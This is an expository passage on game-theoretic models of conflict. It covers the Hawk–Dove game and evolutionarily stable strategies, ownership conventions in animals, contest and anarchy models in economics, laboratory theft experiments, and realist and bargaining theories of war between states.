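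Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced the idea of an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS. If nearly every member of a population follows such a strategy, rare mutants with a different one cannot spread. Write E(J, I) for the average payoff to strategy J against strategy I. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

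While mutants are rare, nearly every opponent follows strategy I, so a strategy's success depends mostly on how well it does against I. If a mutant strategy does as well against I as I does against itself, I must do better than the mutant strategy in the occasional meetings with mutants. Every evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria fail this extra condition for ties.

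### Hawks and doves

Maynard Smith and Price wanted to know why animals of the same species so often fight with restraint. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. This restraint must benefit the individual snake, because if biting won a snake more mates, biters would leave more offspring than wrestlers, even if all-out fighting endangered the species. Danger to the species, which was biologists' usual explanation, therefore can't account for the restraint.

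The best-known model of such contests is the Hawk–Dove game. Writers often credit it to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara (2023) note in *Game theory in biology* that this is not strictly correct. The version below comes from Maynard Smith and Parker's *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976).

Two animals compete for a resource worth *V*. A *hawk* attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A *dove* only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. When two hawks meet, one gains *V* and the other is injured and loses *C*, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets *V* and the dove gets 0. When two doves meet, each has an even chance of getting the resource, so each gets *V*/2 on average.

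If a share *p* of the population are hawks and animals meet at random, the average payoffs are

hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2.

The hawk's advantage is the first minus the second, (*V* − *pC*)/2, which is positive when *p* is below *V*/*C* and negative when *p* is above it. So if *C* is greater than *V*, hawks increase when their share is below *V*/*C* and decrease when it is above, and the population settles at that share. The same result can arise if every animal plays hawk with probability *V*/*C*.

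Suppose *V* is 10 and *C* is 25. The stable share of hawks is then 40%, and two hawks fight in 16% of encounters. Hawks average 0.4 × (−7.5) + 0.6 × 10 = 3, and doves average 0.6 × 5 = 3. If every individual were a dove, the average would be 5. But a population of doves wouldn't last, because a single hawk among them would get 10 from every encounter.

With these numbers the game is chicken, because an animal facing a hawk gets 0 by yielding and −7.5 by fighting. If an injury subtracts only 6 points, the animal gets 2 by fighting, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Hawks then take over completely, and everyone averages 2. Kavka's uncompromisers have the same payoffs as a game with *V* = *C* = 10, which is exactly on the border between the two.

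The hawk-dove model comes closer to deriving fighting from structure alone than the Hobbesian models do. The value of the resource and the danger of the weapons determine which game the animals are in, and the game determines how many of them fight. The model produces a war of all against all only if the benefit of winning is at least as great as the harm from an injury. In the example with 40% hawks, 84% of encounters end without a fight.

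The 40% figure also depends on selection. Sun and Guo (2026) note in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games* that hawks and doves do equally well only at exactly the stable share of hawks. With slightly more hawks, doves do better, and in an evolving population selection then brings the share back to 40%. But an agent that calculated its best choice would have no positive reason to play hawk 40% of the time, and if it thought there were slightly too many hawks, it would always play dove.

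### Retaliation

The 1973 paper used a computer simulation of five strategies, with 2,000 contests for each pairing. Animals could make harmless moves or dangerous ones, and each dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. A win was worth 60 points and a serious injury −100 points, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved.

In a population of hawks, a hawk scored −19.5 on average, while a "mouse", which ran away as soon as its opponent did anything dangerous, scored 19.5, so mice could spread among hawks. *Retaliators* used dangerous moves only after their opponent did. They averaged 29 against each other, and no other strategy did better against them.

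Maynard Smith and Price concluded that retaliation was an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) and that it explained restraint. Their figures don't quite support this, because mice also averaged 29 against both retaliators and each other, so retaliation fails the ESS condition for ties. Maynard Smith and Parker report that Gale and Eaves found another difficulty in 1975. With the same set of strategies, a mixture of hawks and "bullies", which attack but back down if the opponent fights back, is also stable. Which of the two outcomes a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved, so the weapons and rewards don't always determine the result, even when selection takes the place of choice.

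### Keeping what you hold

Maynard Smith and Parker then added one assumption to the Hawk–Dove game, that both animals can tell which of them found the resource first. Being first makes an animal neither stronger nor keener to win. The animals can now follow the rule "attack if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder", which biologists call *Bourgeois*.

Let *V* be 10 and *C* be 25 again, and suppose each animal is the owner half the time. In a population that follows the rule, an animal gets 10 as owner and 0 as intruder, or 5 on average. A mutant that always attacks gets 10 as owner but −7.5 as intruder, or 1.25 on average. One that never attacks averages 2.5. Neither can spread, so the rule is stable. The animals never fight, and they do as well as a population of doves.

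The mixture of hawks and doves is no longer stable once animals can follow such a rule. The resource is just as scarce and injuries are just as harmful, but a visible difference between the animals is enough to replace a steady rate of fighting with peace. Almost any difference would work, since the opposite rule, "attack if you are the intruder, retreat if you are the owner", is stable for the same reason. If the animals are sometimes wrong about who came first, some fights return.

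The opposite rule, under which owners give way to newcomers, seems absurd in practice because owners would keep losing their places. Few people would expect to see it in the wild, which suggests that real ownership usually brings some other advantage.

### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

The classic test of the ownership rule happened by accident. In the summer of 1976, the zoologist Nick Davies was living in Wytham Woods near Oxford when he noticed male speckled wood butterflies guarding patches of sunlight on the ground, where they waited for females. He told Sridhar (*Revisiting Davies 1978*, 2018) that he had not read Maynard Smith and Parker at the time.

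When a second male arrived, the two flew in a brief spiral and the intruder left within seconds. Davies netted an owner, waited for another male to settle in the patch, and then released the first. The newcomer won every time, even if it had been there for only a few minutes and the original owner had been there for hours. In five cases Davies slipped a second male into an occupied patch unnoticed. When the two males eventually met, each behaving as the owner, they fought far longer and harder than usual.

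This apparent evidence for an arbitrary convention has not held up well. According to Leimar and McNamara, later observers found that when an owner left for a while and another male moved in, the original owner typically won the patch back. In a large outdoor cage, males persisted longer if they had recently met females near the territory. Kemp and Wiklund conclude in *Residency effects in animal contests* that residency is not an arbitrary cue in this species.

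Davies now thinks he accepted the theoretical explanation too quickly. He believes sunny patches were plentiful that summer and most males got one sooner or later, so an intruder had little reason to fight for a place that would soon be free. He says contests last longer where patches are scarcer. This explanation gives scarcity a larger role than the convention did, because it makes the peace depend on there being enough patches.

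### Animals with nothing to lose

Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, found a more general problem with the ownership rule. The rule is stable only if *C* is greater than *V*, but both depend on how the rest of the population behaves. Suppose animals need a territory to breed, territories last a long time and vacancies are rare. If everyone respects ownership, an animal without a territory will probably never breed, so it risks almost nothing by fighting.

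Suppose a territory is worth 10 offspring, and an animal that always yields can expect 0.5 offspring from the small chance of finding a vacancy. An animal that attacks an owner has a 10% chance of winning and otherwise dies, so attacking is worth 1 offspring on average, twice as much as yielding. Grafen calls this the *desperado effect*. Owners have to fight to keep their territories, because showing that they would probably win is not enough to deter an animal with such poor prospects.

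The desperadoes resemble Eggers's two people who each need all the water to survive, except that no animal here is short of food or in danger of dying. They are desperate because the population respects ownership. Grafen concludes that ownership can settle disputes only when a single contest doesn't matter very much, as with the butterflies' short-lived patches of sun.

The same reasoning explains when fighting turns lethal. Maynard Smith and Price noted that hawks would be stable in their simulation if retreating were as harmful as a serious injury, as it would be for an animal whose chance to breed depended on one battle. Hawks would also be stable if each dangerous move had a 90% chance of causing serious injury, because striking first would then be an advantage. Leimar and McNamara later argued that animals' future prospects, rather than threats of retaliation, determine whether they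 fight dangerously. Newly emerged honeybee queens are probably related, but they fight to the death because only one can inherit the colony.

Hobbes's people fight because they want to live, but here the payoffs are counted in offspring, so an animal that dies loses only the offspring it would otherwise have had. If it would have had none, it loses nothing in this calculation by dying, and even a small chance of winning is worth the risk.

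### Fig wasps

Male fig wasps are a good test of what makes animals fight, because how much they fight varies greatly between species. The males of many species have no wings and spend their lives inside the fig where they hatched, mating with females before the females fly away. In some species the males have armoured bodies and huge mandibles, which they use to cut each other apart, while in others they don't fight at all.

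The biologist W. D. Hamilton suggested that male fig wasps would fight less when they were more closely related. A gene for sparing a brother could spread, since the brother probably carries it too. Biologists later tested Hamilton's idea in 25 species by collecting figs just before the wasps emerged and scoring the males' injuries, from half a point for a lost antenna to 8 for injuries such as a severed head. They estimated relatedness from the ratio of males to females, which reflects how many mothers laid eggs in each fig.

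Injuries showed no significant link to relatedness after allowing for the species' shared ancestry. However, males were less badly injured in species where more females developed in each fig. The number of females accounted for only about 28% of the variation in injuries, but the direction fits the theory, because a male that loses one female has other chances to mate when there are many.

West, Pen and Griffin explain in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* why kinship made no difference. All the males in a fig compete for the same females. If a male spares his brother, the brother's extra matings are taken from other males in the fig, who are on average as closely related to the first male as the brother is, so the family as a whole gains nothing. As with Hume's partial generosity, caring about one's relatives (or, here, a gene that has the same effect) does not prevent fighting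 if the relatives are competing with each other.

Evidence from other species is mixed. *Male-male lethal combat in the quasi-gregarious parasitoid Anastatus disparis* describes a wasp whose males fight more fiercely when there are more competitors and fight kin no less fiercely than non-kin. But *Male–male aggression peaks at intermediate relatedness in a social spider mite* reports that relatedness does matter in that species, though not in the way Hamilton expected. So the fig wasp result probably comes from how locally the males compete, not from a general rule that kinship is irrelevant.

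### Bacteria that poison their competitors

Bacteria are the example furthest from psychology. Some strains of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, make *colicins*, toxins that kill other strains of the species or its close relatives. The producers are immune to their own colicin. Gillor, Giladi and Riley (2009), in *Persistence of colicinogenic Escherichia coli in the mouse gastrointestinal tract*, studied six strains that each made a colicin and were otherwise genetically identical. They established these strains, and control strains that made no colicin, in the intestines of mice treated with the antibiotic streptomycin, and followed them for 112 days. At first the strains differed only slightly in density. Later the density of the control strains fell sharply, while the producers stayed significantly more numerous.

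Streptomycin disrupts the bacteria that normally live in the gut, so the result may not apply to a healthy animal. *Deciphering the Role of Colicins during Colonization of the Mammalian Gut* reports an experiment in mice whose gut bacteria were intact. A strain that could not make colicin and a strain vulnerable to it each survived when introduced alone. This shows that *E. coli* can live in a healthy gut without making colicin. It is weaker evidence on whether colicin helps against a rival, since neither strain faced a colicin producer in those trials.

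Aggression also doesn't always help a newcomer. A lone hawk does very well among doves, but a few bacteria release only a little toxin, so they first have to find enough food to grow. The University of Oxford's *More than just a food fight* (2025) describes research on bacteria that use toxins while competing for nutrients. The research includes a theorem that, under the model's assumptions, a rare strain with a toxin can invade a community only if it could have invaded without one.

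A colicin attack also kills the attacker, because an *E. coli* cell has to burst to release the toxin. In one laboratory experiment, biologists added a DNA-damaging colicin from another strain, and about 85% of the cells burst and released their own colicin. Bursting can't help the cell itself survive, but the trait can spread by selection if the toxin clears space for surviving cells with the same genes.

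### What takes the place of preferences

The bursting cells show that the payoffs in these models belong to an inherited rule rather than to the individual that follows it. Hawks spread among doves because they leave more offspring than doves, even though their arrival lowers the average payoff from 5 to 3. In a population of limited size, one rule can increase its share only if another's share falls. Selection therefore produces the competing goals that other derivations must assume.

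The conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to agents with a different history. Suppose A and B are two water pumps, and their maker has built each to switch off whenever the other is running. They will never fight over water, even if it is scarce and collisions between them do little damage. A more aggressive pump won't replace them either, because pumps don't reproduce. If the maker kept copying whichever pump brought back the most water, with small random changes, aggressive pumps could spread just as hawks do. The pumps' competing goals would then come from the copying, not the shortage of water.

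The Hawk–Dove derivation assumes an environment with a contested resource that affects reproduction, random meetings, a fixed loss from injury and no enforcer. It also assumes that behaviour varies and is heritable, and that variants that leave more offspring become more common. The animals need no preferences, emotions or reasoning, and no information about each other, except that they must be able to recognise the owner if ownership is to prevent fights.

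## Producing or seizing where there is no law

Hawks and doves compete for something that already exists. People without a government can also make things, by digging wells or planting crops, but time spent sharpening spears leaves less for this work. Economists have built models of anarchy around this trade-off. The agents divide their effort between producing goods, seizing other people's and guarding their own. Each wants as much as it can get, and none enjoys conquest, panics or misjudges the situation.

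### Arming for a share of the water

Suppose A and B find 10 units of water, and each can make weapons before they divide it. Weapons cost effort, which we can measure by the amount of water the same effort is worth. Each agent then gets a share of the water equal to its share of the weapons. If A spends *a* and B spends *b*, A ends up with

10*a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*.

Economists call the rule that determines shares from weapons a *contest success function*. A share can also mean the chance of winning all the water in a fight.

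If neither had weapons, they would split the water and get 5 units each. But then either could take everything by making one knife, with little effort. Each further weapon brings in less water than the last, so A should stop when one more unit of effort would bring in only one more unit of water. A's water rises with *a* at the rate 10*b*/(*a* + *b*)². This rate and the matching one for B both equal 1 when each agent puts in 2.5 units of effort. If B puts in 2.5, A's water minus effort is about 1.9 when A puts in 1, 2.5 when A puts in 2.5, and about 2.2 when A puts in 4.

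Each agent gets 5 units of water, just as it would have without weapons, but has used resources worth 2.5 units on weapons. Half the value of the water is therefore lost even if nobody attacks. Hobbes would call this war, though the model doesn't determine whether the agents fight.

A more general version gives A the share

*a*ᵐ/(*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ),

where *m* is the *decisiveness* of fighting, meaning how much an advantage in weapons matters. An agent with twice its rival's weapons gets about 1.4 times the rival's share when *m* is 0.5, twice when it is 1, and four times when it is 2. For values of *m* up to 2, each agent spends 2.5*m* in equilibrium. The two of them therefore waste a quarter of the water's value when *m* is 0.5 and all of it when *m* is 2. Extra rivals make the waste worse too. If *m* is 1 and ten identical agents compete, they spend 90% of the value between them.

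A and B would each take water from an unarmed neighbour, so both are dominators by Chung's definition. The peaceful agents in the fear models, by contrast, arm because a few of their neighbours might be dangerous. How much A and B spend on arms depends on how much each cares about the other's gains and losses. If each cared half as much about them as about its own, each would spend 1.25 instead of 2.5. If each cared equally about both, neither would have any reason to arm.

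### Selfish agents who stay unarmed

But selfish agents do not always arm. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, studied agents who choose between productive and coercive effort, and found that conflict is not inevitable even if they interact only once.

A small example shows how this can happen. A and B each have 5 hours. In an hour, an agent can either haul one unit of water into a shared tank or work on weapons. If nobody arms, the tank holds 10 units and each agent gets half. Suppose that A's share depends on the difference between the hours *a* and *b* that the two spend on weapons, instead of the ratio:

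1/(1 + *e*^(−*k*(*a* − *b*))).

Here *e* is the constant 2.718…, and *k* measures how effective the weapons are. When *k* is 0.15, an hour of arming against an unarmed B raises A's share from 50% to 54%. But the tank then holds only 9 units, so A gets 4.8 instead of 5. With these numbers, arming leaves an agent with less water whatever the other agent does, and both spend all their time hauling water.

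If *k* is 0.5, A's first hour of arming raises its share to 62%, which gives it 5.6 units even though the tank is smaller. Both agents now arm, and in equilibrium each spends 3 of its 5 hours on weapons and ends up with 2 units of water.

The two cases differ only in how effective the weapons are. In both, the agents are equally selfish and have no enforcer and no future dealings with each other. This is about as close as any of the models so far comes to a purely structural explanation, but it explains peace as well as war. Under the ratio rule, peace was impossible because an agent with a single knife, however bad, took everything from an unarmed rival. That seems too pessimistic where an unarmed agent can hide some of its water or hold on to it with its bare hands.

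Skaperdas also found that cooperation is consistent with one agent dominating the other. Suppose that *k* is 0.15 again, but A hauls only half a unit an hour while B hauls one and a half. The tank would still hold 10 units if nobody armed. A loses only half a unit for each hour it spends making weapons, so it spends about 3 hours on them. B would lose one and a half units an hour, so it keeps hauling. The tank ends up with 8.5 units, of which A gets about 5.2 and B about 3.3, even though B hauled in 7.5 of them. Skaperdas's general point is that, other things being equal, an agent has less power the more its resources add to production.

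These examples leave out the damage that fighting does. *The Costs of Conflict* compares a model in which conflict destroys a fixed amount with one in which the destruction grows with the amount of arms. Conflict does more damage in the second model, so cooperation is more likely.

### When anarchy breaks down

The tank gets emptied once, but agents who fight over land can use what they win to fight again. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) asked when such a struggle can settle into a lasting pattern where everybody both produces and fights. His examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals.

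A balance between two sides can last only if decisiveness, *m*, is below 1. Suppose A and B devote the same fraction of their land to supporting fighters, but B starts with 10% more land. If the fighters then redivide the land by the general rule above, B will have 1.1ᵐ times as much as A. When *m* is 0.5, B's lead shrinks to about 5% after the first division and about 2% after the second. When *m* is 2, it grows to 21%, then 46%, then 114%, and B eventually has nearly everything.

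Even then, a higher *m* means more fighting. In a simple version of the model, output is proportional to the land an agent holds and to the effort it puts into working that land. If the agents anticipate how the land will eventually be divided, each puts a fraction *m*/(2 − *m*) of its effort into fighting. This fraction is a third when *m* is 0.5 and two-thirds when *m* is 0.8, and approaches 1 as *m* approaches 1.

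Anarchy can also fail because the agents become too poor. Suppose the land would yield 10 units of water a day if nobody fought, and each agent needs 2.5 to live. Each gets about 3.3 when *m* is 0.5, but only about 1.7 when *m* is 0.8. With these numbers, incomes fall below subsistence once *m* passes two-thirds, well before the balance of power becomes unstable.

Hirshleifer therefore concluded that anarchy is a fragile "spontaneous order" that survives only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum. If it fails, it may turn into a hierarchy or into what he called *amorphy*, in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them.

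Hirshleifer treated each side as a single agent. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, modeled groups whose members each decide how much to contribute. Members who fight put in their own effort but share the winnings, so each has a reason to leave the fighting to others. Contrary to Hirshleifer's result, production and fighting can then coexist even when *m* is above 1, although the balance becomes less stable as *m* rises. Hirshleifer's breakdown result therefore applies to unified agents and may not hold for groups whose members each look after themselves.

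Patience doesn't necessarily prevent fighting either, although it can sustain peace in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's survey *Economics of Conflict* discusses models in which longer time horizons lead agents to fight when they could have settled. If a victory today permanently weakens the rival, the winner can spend less on weapons for years afterwards, and a patient agent values those savings more.

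### An undisputed order of strength

In all these models, agents can improve their chances by arming. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) removes that possibility. Its agents are ranked from strongest to weakest, and everyone knows the ranking. There is no law, and a stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has without losing anything. The agents want more of every good, up to the limit of what they can consume.

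Piccione and Rubinstein define a *jungle equilibrium* as an allocation in which no agent can do better by taking unclaimed goods or goods held by someone weaker. One always exists, and it can be constructed by letting the strongest agent take its favourite bundle of goods, then the second strongest take its favourite from what remains, and so on. If several people each want one house, for example, the strongest gets his favourite and the weakest gets the one nobody else chose.

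If A is stronger than B and can drink 6 of the 10 units of water, A drinks 6 and B gets the other 4. If A can drink all 10, B gets none. This may be very unfair, but it is *efficient*, since nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the equilibrium is also unique under some technical conditions on preferences and on limits to consumption. (Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, show that other equilibria can appear if these conditions are relaxed slightly.)

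Nobody in the jungle fights, because the weaker agent knows it would lose. Rubinstein remarks at the end of the paper that under complete information a stronger agent can persuade a weaker one to give up its goods without resistance, and that societies often have rituals that help people recognise who is stronger. Power need not be physical. Piccione and Rubinstein mention office car parks, where senior staff get the best spaces. Seniority plays much the same role there as ownership did among Maynard Smith and Parker's animals.

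Piccione and Rubinstein show that scarcity, greed and the absence of law are compatible with a settled allocation. An argument that these conditions lead to fighting needs the further premise that strength is contestable. Hobbes supplied that premise by claiming that people are naturally equal, partly because the weak can join forces. Piccione and Rubinstein's model has no alliances and no incentive to build up strength. They also assume from the start that taking is free and always succeeds, so they do not prove that unequal agents never fight.

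That last omission explains why decisive force seems to have opposite effects in the two kinds of model. In the jungle, the stronger agent always wins, and there is peace because nobody can change the ranking of strength. In Hirshleifer's model, agents can change their strength, so the more decisive an advantage is, the more they will give up to get one.

### Theft in the laboratory

Economists have tested some of these predictions by letting people steal from each other for real money. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, put students in groups of ten for 30 rounds. In each round, every student chose to be a producer or a predator, though the instructions used the neutral labels "Type A" and "Type B". Producers divided their time between making goods and defending them. The students could not talk or see who had chosen what.

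The fraction of the output that producers kept was

1/(1 + *θP*/*D*),

where *P* is the number of predators per producer, *D* is the ratio of time spent on defence to time spent on production, and *θ* measures how effective predation is. Duffy and Kim set *θ* at 3.4, which favours predators. If everyone had produced and nobody had bothered with defence, each student would have earned $6 a round. But a lone predator in such a group would have earned $54. In the predicted equilibrium, seven of the ten are predators and earn $0.60 each, while the three producers spend 70% of their time on defence and earn $0.41. The group as a whole earns about 9% of what it could have.

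The students came fairly close to this prediction. Over the three sessions, an average of 7.36 out of ten chose to be predators, and producers spent 50% of their time on defence. In the last ten rounds, the groups earned between 96% and 117% of the predicted total. One group did not settle as the others did. Its producers spent only 30% of their time on defence, and about eight of its members were predators in a typical round. In two rounds all ten were predators, so nobody produced anything.

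In three other sessions, an eleventh student chose a level of defence that all producers had to adopt, and earned whatever a producer earned. This "government" did not punish theft. It only had to set defence at 80% to make production pay better than predation. By the last ten rounds, the average number of predators had fallen to 0.57. All three students in this role tried lowering defence to 70%, hoping everyone would keep producing, but the number of predators jumped to between four and eight.

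These results look much worse for human nature than those of the one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, in which about half of people cooperated. But the temptation was unusually large, and a student who wanted to cooperate could not tell the others or find out who was stealing. Duffy and Kim also describe two earlier experiments in which the technology of theft had the effect the theory predicts. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith found in 1998 that pairs of subjects produced less when conditions favoured appropriation, and Carter and Anderton found in 2001 that the amount of predation changed with its effectiveness against defence.

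People do better in some experiments where they can organise themselves. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2010), in *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property*, set up an economy in which people gained by specialising and trading, but could also take each other's goods at no cost. Respect for property sometimes arose without outside enforcement, when people formed groups, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded the other members that everyone would benefit from avoiding theft, and showed by their actions that they meant it. Giving subjects private means of protection tended to make the results worse. Kimbrough and colleagues conclude that property is a convention, as Hume argued.

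*Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade* (Kimbrough, 2011) reports a later experiment in which theft was costless. In five of six sessions, people developed a convention of "mutual taking", in which each let the other take goods in exchange. Simulations had not predicted this, although their agents were programmed to reciprocate and to move towards whatever paid better. Once Kimbrough made the convention available to the simulated agents, they adopted it too. Their preferences were therefore suited to the convention, but they were unable to invent it.

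Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) found something similar in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*. They gave people resources that rose and fell at different times for different people. Many began by trying to take from others, who could resist, with losses to both sides. Over time they shifted to giving when they had plenty and receiving when they did not, although the instructions had not suggested this.

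Being able to organise does not guarantee cooperation, though. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2012) let people use their endowment to earn money, plunder others or protect themselves, and allowed some of them to pool resources in groups. The groups did not increase cooperation and may have made the conflict worse. Past experience also matters. In Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson's *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, people who started with unenforced property rights were later less able to build the relationships they needed for long-distance trade. Two groups with the same resources and rules today may therefore behave differently because their histories differ.

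### Assumptions about weapons and about agents

The contest models assume that nobody enforces property rights, that agents can turn effort into strength, and that extra strength brings a larger share. How steeply the share rises with strength determines whether selfish agents arm at all and, in Hirshleifer's model, whether anarchy lasts. In the jungle model, goods are just as scarce, but the order of strength is fixed.

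The agents know the value of the prize and how weapons affect its division, and in equilibrium they correctly anticipate how much their rivals will arm. In the jungle they know who is stronger. They are always selfish, but they need not be hostile or proud. They must also be able to compare the gain from one more weapon with the goods they could have made instead, or learn to behave as if they had. The laboratory subjects who escaped the war of theft did so by thinking of an option that the simulated agents had missed.

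## War between states and the bargain that could prevent it

The kings Hobbes described had no authority above them, and states today are in much the same position. Scholars called *structural realists* (or *neorealists*) have tried to explain war by this fact alone, without appealing to what leaders or nations are like.

### Anarchy in place of human nature

Earlier realists, most famously Hans Morgenthau, traced the struggle between states to human nature, especially a desire for power over others. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz objected that human nature is the same in peacetime as in wartime, so it can't explain the change from one to the other. He emphasised anarchy instead, writing that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it".

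Anarchy also exists in peacetime, so it can't explain why any particular war happens. Waltz accepted this and called anarchy a permissive cause, meaning that it explains why wars can keep happening. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he compared states to firms. Economists can explain how a market behaves without looking inside each firm, and Waltz thought a theory of international politics could likewise ignore what goes on inside states. He did assume that states want at least to survive.

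The *security dilemma* is the usual explanation of how anarchy leads to fighting. States that arm for their own safety make their neighbours less safe, as A and B did when each made a second spear to guard its well.

John Mearsheimer drew a more aggressive conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok, 2025) summarizes his theory as assuming that great powers live under anarchy, have some ability to attack one another, can never be sure of each other's intentions, put survival first, and are rational. Mearsheimer infers that each will try to become the most powerful state in its region, because that is the safest position. Of these assumptions, only anarchy and the ability to attack describe the states' environment, while the others concern the states' information, preferences and reasoning.

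Slenzok reports that several critics find the same premises in Waltz, who concluded that states would usually settle for a balance of power. Trying to become dominant is dangerous, even if dominance itself may be safe. Of the five attempts Mearsheimer discusses, only the United States' succeeded. Napoleonic France, Germany (twice) and Japan failed disastrously.

### States that want only security

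The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that the security dilemma cannot explain much by itself. If every state wants only security and all of them know it, none has anything to fear. If some are known to be greedy, the others are in danger, but the danger comes from greed and not from a security dilemma. Schweller concluded that structural realists were relying on greedy states without admitting it.

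They could reply that peaceful states don't know that the others are peaceful. Andrew Kydd answered in 1997 that states can find out, because a peaceful state can make gestures that a greedy one would not. Suppose a state can demolish a fort on its neighbour's border. A peaceful state, which wants only security, loses 1 by giving up the fort and gains 3 once its neighbour trusts it. A greedy state would gain 4 from being trusted, since it could catch the neighbour off guard, but it would lose 5 by giving up a fort it needed for the attack. Only the peaceful state demolishes its fort, so the neighbour has good reason to trust a state that does.

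Withdrawing a single patrol would not prove that a state is peaceful, because a greedy state could do the same at little risk. But a very large gesture could be fatal if the neighbour were greedy. Kydd later argued that states can build trust in stages, with stakes that are low but not too low.

Whether a suitable gesture exists depends partly on weapons. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only if offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart and neither kind has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, for example, greedy states also buy defensive weapons, so buying them doesn't show that a state is peaceful, and a peaceful state has to make much larger concessions to prove its motives.

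Alexander Wendt objected to structural realism in a different way in the 1992 article *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*. Wendt argued that anarchy has no logic of its own, because how states treat each other depends on what they have come to believe about each other and themselves. Wendt's *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) describes three "cultures" of anarchy. All three lack a world government, but states see one another as enemies in the first, which Wendt calls Hobbesian, as rivals in the second and as friends in the third. This fits the laboratory economies in which people with the same resources and rules behaved differently because of their past dealings.

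The structural realists' best reply is that trust is always fragile. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Rosato adds, in a piece for Harvard's Belfer Center, that aggressive states try to look peaceful, while peaceful ones may try to look aggressive to deter attackers. Future intentions are even harder to know, because demolishing a fort may show what a state's present government wants but nothing about the government that will be in power in twenty years.

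This is a strong reply to Kydd, but the argument still depends on the possibility of greed. It replaces the claim that some states are greedy with the claim that any of them might be, now or later, much as Hobbes did in the preface to *De Cive*. How much a state should do about that possibility depends on how it weighs survival against everything else. Slenzok argues that Mearsheimer's conclusion requires states to treat survival as an absolute goal and sacrifice anything else to reduce the danger even slightly. Real states accept some danger to spend money on other things.

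The conclusion is also about competition rather than war. *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026), a recent structural realist account, argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and almost always compete for the means to security, but such competition could last a century without a battle.

### A split that both sides prefer to war

Fearon (1995) made a more basic objection in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Under anarchy nothing stops states from using force, but both sides suffer losses whoever wins. Fearon therefore asked why two states that can foresee those losses don't agree on a settlement that avoids them.

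Suppose A and B can fight over the 10 units of water, and the winner takes everything. A would win with probability 0.6, and each side would lose the equivalent of 1 unit by fighting. On average, fighting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 units to A and 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 units to B. Any split that gives A more than 5 units and less than 7 is better for both than fighting. For example, if A takes 6 units and B takes 4, each is 1 unit better off.

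In general, if the stake is worth *V*, A wins with probability *p*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ, both prefer any split that gives A between

*pV* − *c*ᴬ and *pV* + *c*ᴮ.

Fearon calls this the *bargaining range*. Its width is *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ, the amount the two sides save by not fighting, so the range exists whenever fighting is costly.

The range exists even if one side would gain by going to war. If A now holds only 4 units, it would do better on average to fight, since war is worth 5. But B would rather give A another 1.5 units than fight, and A would rather accept them. A's expected gain from war is therefore not enough to explain a war, though many scholars would consider it sufficient. The range also exists when A is much stronger. If A would win with probability 0.9, the range moves to between 8 and 10 units for A, which is bad for B but no worse than war.

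So conflict of interest and anarchy are not enough to make agents like these fight, even though each cares only about itself. Deriving war also requires explaining why they don't agree on one of those splits, or why they can't keep to it.

### Secrets and bluffing

The agents may disagree about who would win. If A thinks it has a 90% chance and B thinks its own chance is 70%, A wants at least 8 units and B at least 6, which together is more than there is to divide. With these costs, no split satisfies both if their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 120%.

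Fearon argues, however, that fully rational agents with the same information would make the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one must know something that the other doesn't, such as the quality of its troops. Sharing this information would help them avoid a destructive fight, so we also need to explain why they keep it secret.

They could also agree about the odds but not know how much the other side minds fighting. Suppose A can take as much of the water as it likes, and B can then accept this or fight. A knows that it would win with probability 0.6 and that it would lose 1 unit by fighting, whatever the outcome. It thinks there is a 40% chance that B is tough and would also lose only 1 unit by fighting, and a 60% chance that B is weak and would lose 3. B will let A have up to 7 units if it is tough and up to 9 if it is weak.

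If A takes 7, it gets 7 for certain. If it takes 9, there is a 60% chance that B is weak and lets A keep 9, and a 40% chance that B is tough and fights, which is worth 5 to A. The average is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4. A therefore takes 9, and there is a 40% chance of war even though neither agent has made a mistake.

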